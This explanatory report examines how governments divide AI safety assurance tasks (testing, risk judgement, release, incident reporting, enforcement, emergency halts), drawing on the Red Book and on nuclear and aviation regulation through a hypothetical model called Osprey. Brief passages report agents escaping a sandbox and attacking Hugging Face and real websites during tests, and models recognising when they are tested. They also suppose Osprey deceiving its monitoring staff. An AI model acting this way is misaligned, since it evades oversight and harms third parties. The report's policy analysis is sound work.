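# Government roles in AI safety assurance: legal authority, emergency powers and coordination kept apart from technical evaluation

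## Who does what when an AI model's safety is checked

AI safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that an AI system meets a stated level of safety. The companies that build AI systems do most of the testing. Private testing organisations, government laboratories, regulators, courts and ministers handle other parts of the work, and the division differs from country to country. Some governments have set up expert institutes that test the most capable models but have no power to regulate the companies behind them. Two prominent ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since 2026 officially CAISSI). Whether this arrangement is sensible depends on which of the tasks involved in checking a model can safely be done by the same organisation.

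### Frontier models and the harms at issue

The models in question are general-purpose, so one model can write text, produce code, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas older AI software did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies make these models. A developer first gathers and cleans a very large body of text and other data. In pre-training, it runs that data through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until they capture general patterns in the data. In post-training, it prepares the model for use by giving it worked examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify. The developer then adds a chat window, web access, content filters and other software, releases the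 result, and continues to monitor and update it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers have instead set thresholds for computing power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), a bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026, uses the same figure. Computing power is a less precise guide to danger than capability, but a company knows its computing budget before training begins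 and can learn what the model can do only by testing it. Because a fixed threshold can become outdated, California's Department of Technology must advise the state legislature every year from 2027 on whether to change the definition.

Assurance for these models aims mainly at three harms, and cyberattack is the most immediate. Models can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2026, agents attacked real targets during tests. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes OpenAI models that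 escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online library popular with software developers.

A model might also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by supplying details about pathogens or expert-level laboratory instructions. The evidence for this risk is harder to interpret because nobody can run an experiment in which someone builds a real weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It is uncertain how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop that novice.

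The remaining harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary abilities. They were writing before the sandbox escapes of 2026, although escaping a sandbox is a much smaller event than loss of control.

California's statute sets a legal threshold for the three harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition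 excludes biased decisions and everyday errors, however much total harm they cause.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a Californian company called Northmoor has just trained a model named Osprey. Northmoor takes in more than $500 million a year, so it is a "large frontier developer" under the state's law and has heavier duties.

Someone has to run evaluations of Osprey, which are technical tests of what an AI model can or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the main techniques. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of a model's abilities. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the institute found that language models went from about 5% correct in 2021 to 60% in 2023. In red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model trying to bring out dangerous abilities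 or break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what a person could do with the model to what they could do with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task and measure how far it gets.

Northmoor's own staff would normally check a model's safety in two stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how internal teams at the forum's member AI companies first assess a model's capabilities and then assess its mitigations, the measures meant to contain those capabilities. Fixes and further tests follow. Northmoor may also choose to bring in an evaluator, meaning any public or private body other than the developer that tests models or audits developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluation. Outside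 evaluators who are given access often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before the public release.

Test results have known weaknesses as evidence of a model's safety. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so a model may do well partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

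An audit checks whether a developer follows its own stated safety rules or a legal requirement. An evaluation might find that Osprey can write a working attack on a bank's software, while an audit would check whether Northmoor ran the tests it had promised, secured the weights as it said it would, and let its safety staff finish their work before the launch date. Neither check can replace the other, since a company can be careful and still have a dangerous model, or be careless with a harmless one. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to mean a third party verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They argue for looking at the whole organisation partly because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

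Next, someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the tests show that Osprey can guide a novice through part of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that Northmoor's filter blocks most such requests but misses a few. Testing can't determine whether those few misses are acceptable. In California, the developer decides this using thresholds it sets in its own published safety framework.

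Releasing a model is a separate decision from accepting its risk, though the same executives usually make both in one meeting. Northmoor could find the risk acceptable and still hold Osprey back for business reasons, or, under a different law, have to wait for an official to agree. If Northmoor runs Osprey on its own computers, it can later withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the weights once the company publishes them for anyone to download. Either way, California requires the company to publish a report, by the time of release, that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far any outside evaluators were involved.

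Three months later Osprey, which Northmoor is using internally, deceives the staff who monitor it in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute classes this as a critical safety incident, and Northmoor has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. Receiving these reports is a separate task, because a report is useful only if the recipient can understand it and knows whom to warn.

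If it comes out that Northmoor skipped tests that its framework promised, yet another office handles the breach. Only California's Attorney General can bring the case, a court hears it, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

Ordering a halt is different again, because it is meant to stop a danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule. If criminals found a way round Osprey's safeguards and began using it against hospitals, the Californian act would give no official the power to take it offline, and an order would have to rest on some other law. The FRONTIER Act would create one route to such an order, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), also from the office of Rep. Trahan. A government-licensed private evaluator (an independent verification organisation, or IVO) that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to a cabinet secretary.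 The secretary would then consider an emergency order, a binding and time-limited instruction to suspend or restrict the model.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Victims might sue Northmoor. A minister who ordered a halt, or declined to, would face questions in the legislature. Testers may have disclaimed responsibility in advance. AISI, for example, stated in 2024 that its feedback to developers came with no warranty of accuracy and that it was not responsible for their release decisions.

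### The parties and their powers

In Osprey's case the developer holds most of the tasks, but nothing about the tasks themselves requires that. Each could go to someone else.

| Task | What it settles | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | What it can do, and whether its safeguards hold | Developer, private evaluator, government testing institute, regulator with its own laboratory |
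| Judge the risk | Whether the remaining danger is tolerable | Developer, regulator, minister, or a legislature that writes a limit into law |
| Release the model | Whether and how people get access | Developer, alone or with a regulator's permission |
| Receive incident reports | Who learns of a failure, and how soon | Government testing institute, regulator, emergency office |
| Penalise a breach | Whether the developer broke a rule, and what it pays | Regulator, or an attorney general or prosecutor before a court |
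| Order a halt | Whether use must stop now | Minister, regulator, court |
| Answer for the result | Who explains, compensates or loses office | Developer, regulator, minister, private evaluator for its own findings |

Evidence bodies and regulators are easy to confuse because both may be public bodies staffed by experts. A regulator has legal power to make or enforce binding rules, while an evidence body produces findings and advice but cannot issue binding orders. AISI is an evidence body. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that it will not designate any system as safe. The paper also argues for a public tester on the grounds that only governments can run evaluations that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. The idea has spread, and the International Network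 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of a network for this kind of work.

A body's label depends on its powers, not its name. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly collects and reviews reports, but it may also adopt regulations that let developers meet an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. This is a small part of a regulator's job, though the office cannot fine anyone.

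### Three kinds of independence

People who call for "independent" checks on AI may mean any of three things, and a body can have one without the others.

The most familiar kind of independence is independence from the developer. An evaluator that needs a company's money, or its permission to see the next model, has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's 2026 laws on AI evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators themselves say they are careful because they want companies to let them back in.

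Independence from political direction means that a minister cannot decide what the testers look at, what they publish or who leads them. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors free of both commercial and political influence. Government institutes are better placed to avoid commercial influence than political influence. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million of public funding a year, so it does not rely on fees from developers, though it does rely on their cooperation for early access to models. It is also part of a government department, and it advertises the backing of the prime minister's office as one of its strengths. That backing probably helps it hire people and get responses from companies. But its place in government does not make it independent of ministers, so that independence has to come from another source.

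The third kind is independence from the enforcer. A company's engineers may tell more to a tester that has no power to punish, and such a tester has no enforcement case of its own to win when it reports results. AISI has this independence because it enforces nothing. A regulator with an in-house laboratory would lack it, even if no company paid the regulator and no minister could instruct it.

Separating these roles can have drawbacks. Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a review with no consequence attached is not meaningful oversight, and a finding that passes through several offices before anyone can act on it may arrive too late. Expertise is also scarce. One advocate of licensed evaluators told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and a government that gave each task to a different body would need people who understand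 the models in every one. However, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, warns in a critique of a US executive order on testing frontier models that if one body both sets the standards and verifies compliance, nobody is left with the technical knowledge to catch its errors.

Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict most over the first two tasks in Osprey's story. The people who ran the tests know most about what the results mean, which is a good reason to let them judge whether the risk is acceptable. But anyone who will have to defend that judgement has a reason to want a particular result.

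## Why measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it are different tasks

US regulators faced this conflict in the 1970s, when federal agencies had to decide whether to restrict asbestos, formaldehyde, saccharin and many other substances, often on thin evidence. Scientists, companies and public-interest groups criticized how the agencies estimated the risks. Congress asked for a study of whether another body should make the estimates. The resulting report was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book.

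### The Red Book's distinction

The Red Book divides regulation into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. For a factory solvent, assessors would ask whether it causes cancer, how the probability of cancer rises with the dose, and how much workers breathe in. They would then combine the answers into a statement of the risk and its uncertainty. Risk management is the choice of what to do about the solvent. Officials compare options such as a ban or an exposure limit, considering engineering, cost and politics as well as health.

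The committee had two main reasons for separating risk assessment from risk management. First, they need different skills, because assessment aims at accuracy while management weighs health against other things people value. Second, if people see that the cost of a ban has affected how an agency reads the science, they stop trusting the science and the decision loses legitimacy. The committee thought even the appearance of such influence could do this.

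Even so, the committee asked only for a "clear conceptual distinction", not separate organisations. It had looked at four federal agencies with different structures and found no clear evidence that separating the staff protected the science. This is weak evidence against separation, because the agencies differed in so many other ways that the committee called its predictions "unavoidably judgmental". Its stronger argument was that separation would hinder communication. Assessors have to know which options officials are considering before they can estimate the risk that would remain under each one, and officials need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain the estimates are. A separate body might also deliver its findings too late to be useful.

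The committee therefore preferred procedures to reorganisation. Before deciding anything, an agency would publish a written assessment that separated the science from the policy. Outside scientists would review the assessment, and all agencies would follow common guidelines for interpreting incomplete data.

These conclusions apply only partly to AI. In the four agencies, both the assessors and the decision-makers worked for the public. In the invented case of Northmoor and its model Osprey, the company both assesses the risk and decides whether to release the model, and it profits from the release. It gets the same benefit from close communication between assessors and decision-makers, but it has a much stronger reason than the agencies did to want a particular answer.

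### A threshold for ordering a halt

Suppose criminals have found a way round Osprey's safeguards, and a minister with the necessary power is considering a three-month halt. Let p be the probability that, without a halt, the model causes a disaster in those three months. Let L be the loss that the halt would prevent in that case, and c the cost of halting. Leaving Osprey running has an expected loss of p × L, while halting it costs c for certain. The halt is worth ordering when

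p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

The threshold probability is therefore p* = c / L. If halting costs $2 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, p* is 2%. At a probability of 3%, the minister should order the halt, even though there is a 97% chance that nothing would have happened without it and most halts ordered at that probability would look unnecessary afterwards.

An evaluator can estimate much or all of p. Tests show what Osprey can do and how often its safeguards fail, though the police may know more about who is trying to misuse it. L and c also depend partly on facts. If the criminals could switch to another company's model and still do half the damage, the halt would prevent only $50 billion of damage, and the threshold would double to 4%.

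But someone also has to decide which losses count and for how much. This includes deciding how much money the minister should treat as equal to a death, whether deaths abroad count equally, and whether Northmoor's lost revenue should count as much as a hospital's lost service. Testing Osprey cannot settle these questions. They are public decisions, and the people who make them should have to defend them in public.

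The minister must also decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the evaluators can say only that p lies between 1% and 5%. At 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion, so a halt costs $1 billion more than it saves. At 5%, the expected loss is $5 billion, so a halt saves $3 billion more than it costs. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 3% and the minister should halt. If there is an 80% chance that p is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%, the average is 1.8% and the minister should not halt.

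The evaluators will often have no good basis for choosing between those two sets of weights. Two ministers who read the same report can then reach different decisions because they disagree about which mistake is worse. A minister who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome will order the halt, while one who thinks a government needs strong proof before it shuts down a product will wait until even the lowest estimate passes 2%.

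The formula is a limited guide to action. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and that it deals poorly with harms that have no price. A minister could reasonably refuse to put a dollar figure on L. That refusal would still be a judgement about values, and the evaluator would have no special authority to make it.

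### The objection from inductive risk

Some philosophers of science deny that the evaluator's estimate of p can be purely factual. Their argument rests on inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, the scientist has made a value judgement before any official sees the result.

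Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. Regulators came to rely on a two-year rat study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined its liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 reading, in which seven pathologists settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

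Many of the slides were borderline. Counting doubtful growths as cancer protects public health but may cause needless regulation, while dismissing them may leave a harmful substance unregulated. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because they could recognise the high-dose slides by the liver damage.

The size of the study involved a similar choice. With 50 female rats at each dose, it could not detect one extra cancer per hundred rats, a rate that would matter in a population of millions. Using more rats would have reduced the risk of both false alarms and missed dangers, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a study of just 200 rats.

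AI evaluators face the same problem. Suppose Osprey completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who runs it 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no successes (0.99 to the power of 50). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 attempts. Whether the extra 250 are worth the time and money depends on how bad it would be to miss the ability. The tester also has to choose which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model, and whether a nearly correct answer counts as a success.

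### How far the replies succeed

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey, so no single verdict can suit both. They can still use the same probability, because each can weigh it against their own stakes. By the same reasoning, Osprey's evaluators should tell the minister "between 1% and 5%" and avoid the words "safe" and "dangerous".

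Rudner had already replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Steele later defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by looking at the form their reports have to take.

Douglas's examples raise a more practical problem for Jeffrey's advice. The probability a minister receives depends on dozens of small choices, like the pathologists' borderline calls, that the minister can neither see nor reverse. The advice is still useful, though limited, because it stops evaluators from hiding the largest value judgement, the final verdict, inside a technical report.

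An accountable body can make many of the smaller choices in advance. The Red Book committee recognised that assessments contain policy choices, and it wanted its guidelines to settle them. *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), published by the National Research Council's parent body, the National Academies, explained that without a general policy, these choices would fall to individual assessors, or to managers who already wanted to regulate or not to. For AI, such a policy might fix the number of attempts, say how to score partial successes, and require evaluators to report the top of the range as well as the middle. These rules would still reflect value judgments, but a public body would have made them openly, before anyone knew which company would gain.

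No guideline can anticipate everything, however. The seven pathologists of 1990 still had to vote, even though they were using a new classification system meant to make the categories clearer. Douglas's doctoral thesis, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values. That seems right, but assessment and management can still be separate tasks, because evaluators can make some value judgements without being entitled to decide how much danger the public should accept.

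### Bringing the two tasks closer together

By the 2000s, American risk assessment had a different problem, which was delay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been working on its assessment of one solvent, trichloroethylene, since the 1980s. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Academies advised the agency to treat assessment as a way of comparing options rather than as an end in itself. Officials, assessors and affected groups would first agree on the problem and the possible responses. Assessors would then estimate the risk under each response, and officials would choose a response.

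This changes what the minister in the Osprey case should ask for. Suppose the evaluators' best estimate of p is 3%. If the only alternative is doing nothing, a halt is clearly worthwhile. But suppose Northmoor could instead limit Osprey to customers whose identity it has checked. This would cost $0.3 billion, and the evaluators think it would reduce p to 1%.

| Option | Cost of the measure | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected loss | Total |
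|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Osprey running | $0 | 3% | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Limit it to checked customers | $0.3 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Halt it completely | $2 billion | 0% | $0 | $2 billion |

The restriction is now the best choice, and the minister would have missed it if the evaluators had reported only the 3%. The evaluators could not have estimated the 1% unless someone had told them the restriction was an option.

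Closer contact also gives officials more chances to pressure the assessors. In 2009, the National Academies kept the Red Book's distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, and insisted that officials' preferences must not inappropriately influence the assessment. They also proposed trial projects to find out, among other things, how well the safeguards against such influence worked, which was still unknown.

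### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Frontier developers combine the two tasks in their published safety frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Northmoor might promise to add protections once Osprey can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Assessment means finding out whether Osprey has reached that point, while management means choosing the point and deciding which protections are enough.

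A capability threshold does not show how much risk the company accepts. Ziosi and colleagues contrast such thresholds with the limits some other industries state as probabilities. In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition or give a maximum probability.

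Some developers also measure risk against a moving baseline, asking how much a new model adds compared with the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that each step can then look small while the total risk keeps growing. They also find that developers often leave out the safety margin required by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The margin is meant to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that fail, so leaving it out is a decision about which errors to tolerate.

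One reason to let developers set the thresholds is that they know their models best. Another is that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that industry frameworks may help bring about agreement.

If the decision to halt is left to a company, even an honest and careful one can set the wrong threshold by counting only the losses it would have to pay for. Suppose Northmoor would bear $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost of a halt, but could pay only $10 billion towards a $100 billion disaster before it went bankrupt. Under the threshold formula, if it counted only its own money, it would halt at a 15% probability of disaster ($1.5 billion ÷ $10 billion), while the public's threshold is 2% ($2 billion ÷ $100 billion). Concern for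 its reputation or for the victims might lower the company's threshold.

A public body could set the tolerable risk, and developers could work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep a model within it. The FRONTIER Act's test of "acceptable" mitigation raises the same question of who decides. Aviation already divides the work roughly this way, with the Federal Aviation Administration rather than manufacturers setting the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. But a public limit works only if officials act when a risk estimate exceeds it, and the agency did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash.

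## What nuclear power and aviation show about mixing roles

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, although it had the legal power to ground the aircraft and soon had its own estimate of the danger. It no longer had a duty to promote air travel, because Congress had voted in 1996 to end that duty. Nuclear regulation failed differently in the United States before 1975 and in Japan before 2011, where the officials who judged reactor safety belonged to organisations that also wanted more reactors built. People cite all three cases as reasons to separate roles, but they do not all involve the same roles, and some of the later reforms combined roles.

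### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible in the United States. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Our History*). Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, described these roles as "inseparable and incompatible". They were hard to separate because most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its laboratories.

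The AEC partly separated regulation from reactor development. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a director who reported directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved them to offices in another town. But the same commissioners still made the final decisions on both development and safety, and most of the money went to development. A report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), lists 1,400 regulatory staff out of 7,439. Regulation received 3.8% of the AEC's combined budget for civilian reactor development and regulation in 1969, and 14% in 1974.

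The conflict did the most damage in a dispute over emergency cooling. A reactor core needs cooling water even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. If a large pipe breaks, an emergency system is supposed to flood the core. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that if this system failed, a loss of coolant could lead to a breach of the containment building, which the commission had treated as the last line of defence. Preventing a disaster therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, but there was very little experimental evidence that it worked.

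According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study the problem, but then diverted money from that project to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that its chairman considered a national priority. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had caused the loss of coolant.

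The small core differed from a real one in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the Joint Committee, the congressional body that oversaw it. At the time, utilities and the committee were pressing for faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the commission announced interim safety criteria, which it had decided to issue before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

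Public hearings on the criteria later took 135 days and produced some small but important revisions, so the AEC's engineering judgement may have been roughly right. According to the same history, its regulatory staff also made cautious assumptions and imposed requirements that the industry opposed. But once the commission had hidden an awkward result, outsiders had good reason to doubt its other assurances. The Red Book committee would warn about this kind of loss of legitimacy a decade later.

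### What Congress separated in 1974

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC, but for different reasons. Critics thought it was too close to the industry. Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

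| Work of the AEC | Agency responsible from 1975 |
|---|---|
| Developing reactors and running the national laboratories | Energy Research and Development Administration (later part of the Department of Energy) |
| Producing nuclear weapons | Energy Research and Development Administration |
| Licensing and inspecting commercial reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Protecting commercial nuclear material from theft and sabotage | NRC |
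| Research on the safety of licensed reactors | NRC, with access to the other agency's laboratories |

The original bill would have left the regulator dependent on the development agency or outside contractors for its safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected that this would make the separation incomplete, and it gave the regulator its own research staff. The committee expected the reorganisation to cost about $4 million more a year, mostly for this technical capability. Congress separated promotion from regulation but kept technical evaluation and regulation in the same agency.

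The NRC was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had also cut back the cooling. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. The NRC did not have to promote nuclear power, but that had not made it good at noticing a warning and passing it on.

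Governments later wrote the principle of separation into a treaty, the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Article 8 (published by the Centre for International Law and the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) requires each country to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each country must also ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not explicitly require separate ministries, and it gives no test of when a separation is effective. Japan joined the convention in the 1990s but kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

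### Fukushima and Japan's new regulator

That regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office reviewed its work but could not give orders to the power companies. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

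Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry, which interviewed more than a thousand people and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (the NAIIC report) in July 2012. The inquiry concluded that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Since 2006, both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to.

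The inquiry also found that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission decided not to require plants to withstand a long loss of power, and asked the power companies to draft the justification. The commission was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so its place in government cannot explain the decision. It lacked the expertise, or perhaps the confidence, to work out the answer without the companies.

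A separate government inquiry put more weight on NISA's lack of capacity. According to the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* on the site of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, NISA had too few staff to hold more than a handful of exchanges with foreign regulators. It knew it should review Japan's rules against international standards but mostly failed to. Nobody had fully analysed the risks that earthquakes, tsunamis, fires and volcanoes posed to the plants, partly because the methods were immature and partly because staff were busy with other earthquake checks. An independent agency with the same budget could have failed in the same ways.

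Political pressure affected NISA during the accident itself. On 12 March its deputy director-general told reporters that a core meltdown was possible. The Prime Minister's Office had not heard this beforehand and asked to see future announcements in advance. NISA then decided to get the office's consent before each announcement, and some of its spokespeople began avoiding the word "meltdown". Two days later, when one spokesman left the possibility open at a press conference, a colleague played it down. The government inquiry called such remarks extremely inappropriate because they misled residents and emergency workers.

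The government first proposed a new regulator in a January 2012 bill. Members of the Diet replaced it with their own bill for a more independent body, according to a Nuclear Regulation Authority document. The resulting law took effect on 19 September 2012, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024). The law's first article lists among its aims solving the problems that arise when one organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy.

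The law, in the translation published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012), puts the authority under the Ministry of the Environment but has its chairman and four commissioners exercise their powers independently. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and may dismiss a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct only after hearing the authority's views and with the consent of both houses. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator or an association of operators may serve, and the authority must publish rules on research donations from the industry. The chairman can act alone in a nuclear emergency if there is no time to call a meeting.

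Japan also brought scattered tasks together under the authority, which sets standards, regulates reactors, monitors radiation and investigates accidents. It started with 500 staff and an annual budget of ¥50 billion (about $600 million), as World Nuclear News reported in *New Japanese regulator takes over*. Many of the staff came from the old regulators, and in 2014 the authority absorbed a separate body of technical specialists that had supported NISA. Like the American reform, Japan's separated promotion from regulation while putting more technical expertise inside the regulator.

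Some evidence suggests that the new body is more willing to refuse operators. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor restart under its post-accident standards for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga plant. The IAEA sent reviewers in January and February 2026 and delivered their report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan's ambassador to the agency, Kaifu (2026), said in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that the reviewers had found the regulator highly independent. Such reviews deserve limited weight, though, because a 2007 IAEA mission also judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's promotional arm.

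### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated an airliner that first flew in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so at steep nose-up angles the aircraft tended to pitch up even more. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

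This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees did much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a company's own staff check designs and approve documents on its behalf. The company pays these employees and manages their careers, but they represent the FAA when they do delegated work. The FAA decides which tasks to keep for itself, and it can only choose well if it knows which parts of a design are new or dangerous.

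The FAA often lacked current information about MCAS. Boeing first designed the software for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016, after flight tests, it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far in one activation. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. When the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, the officials responsible still had the old version in mind.

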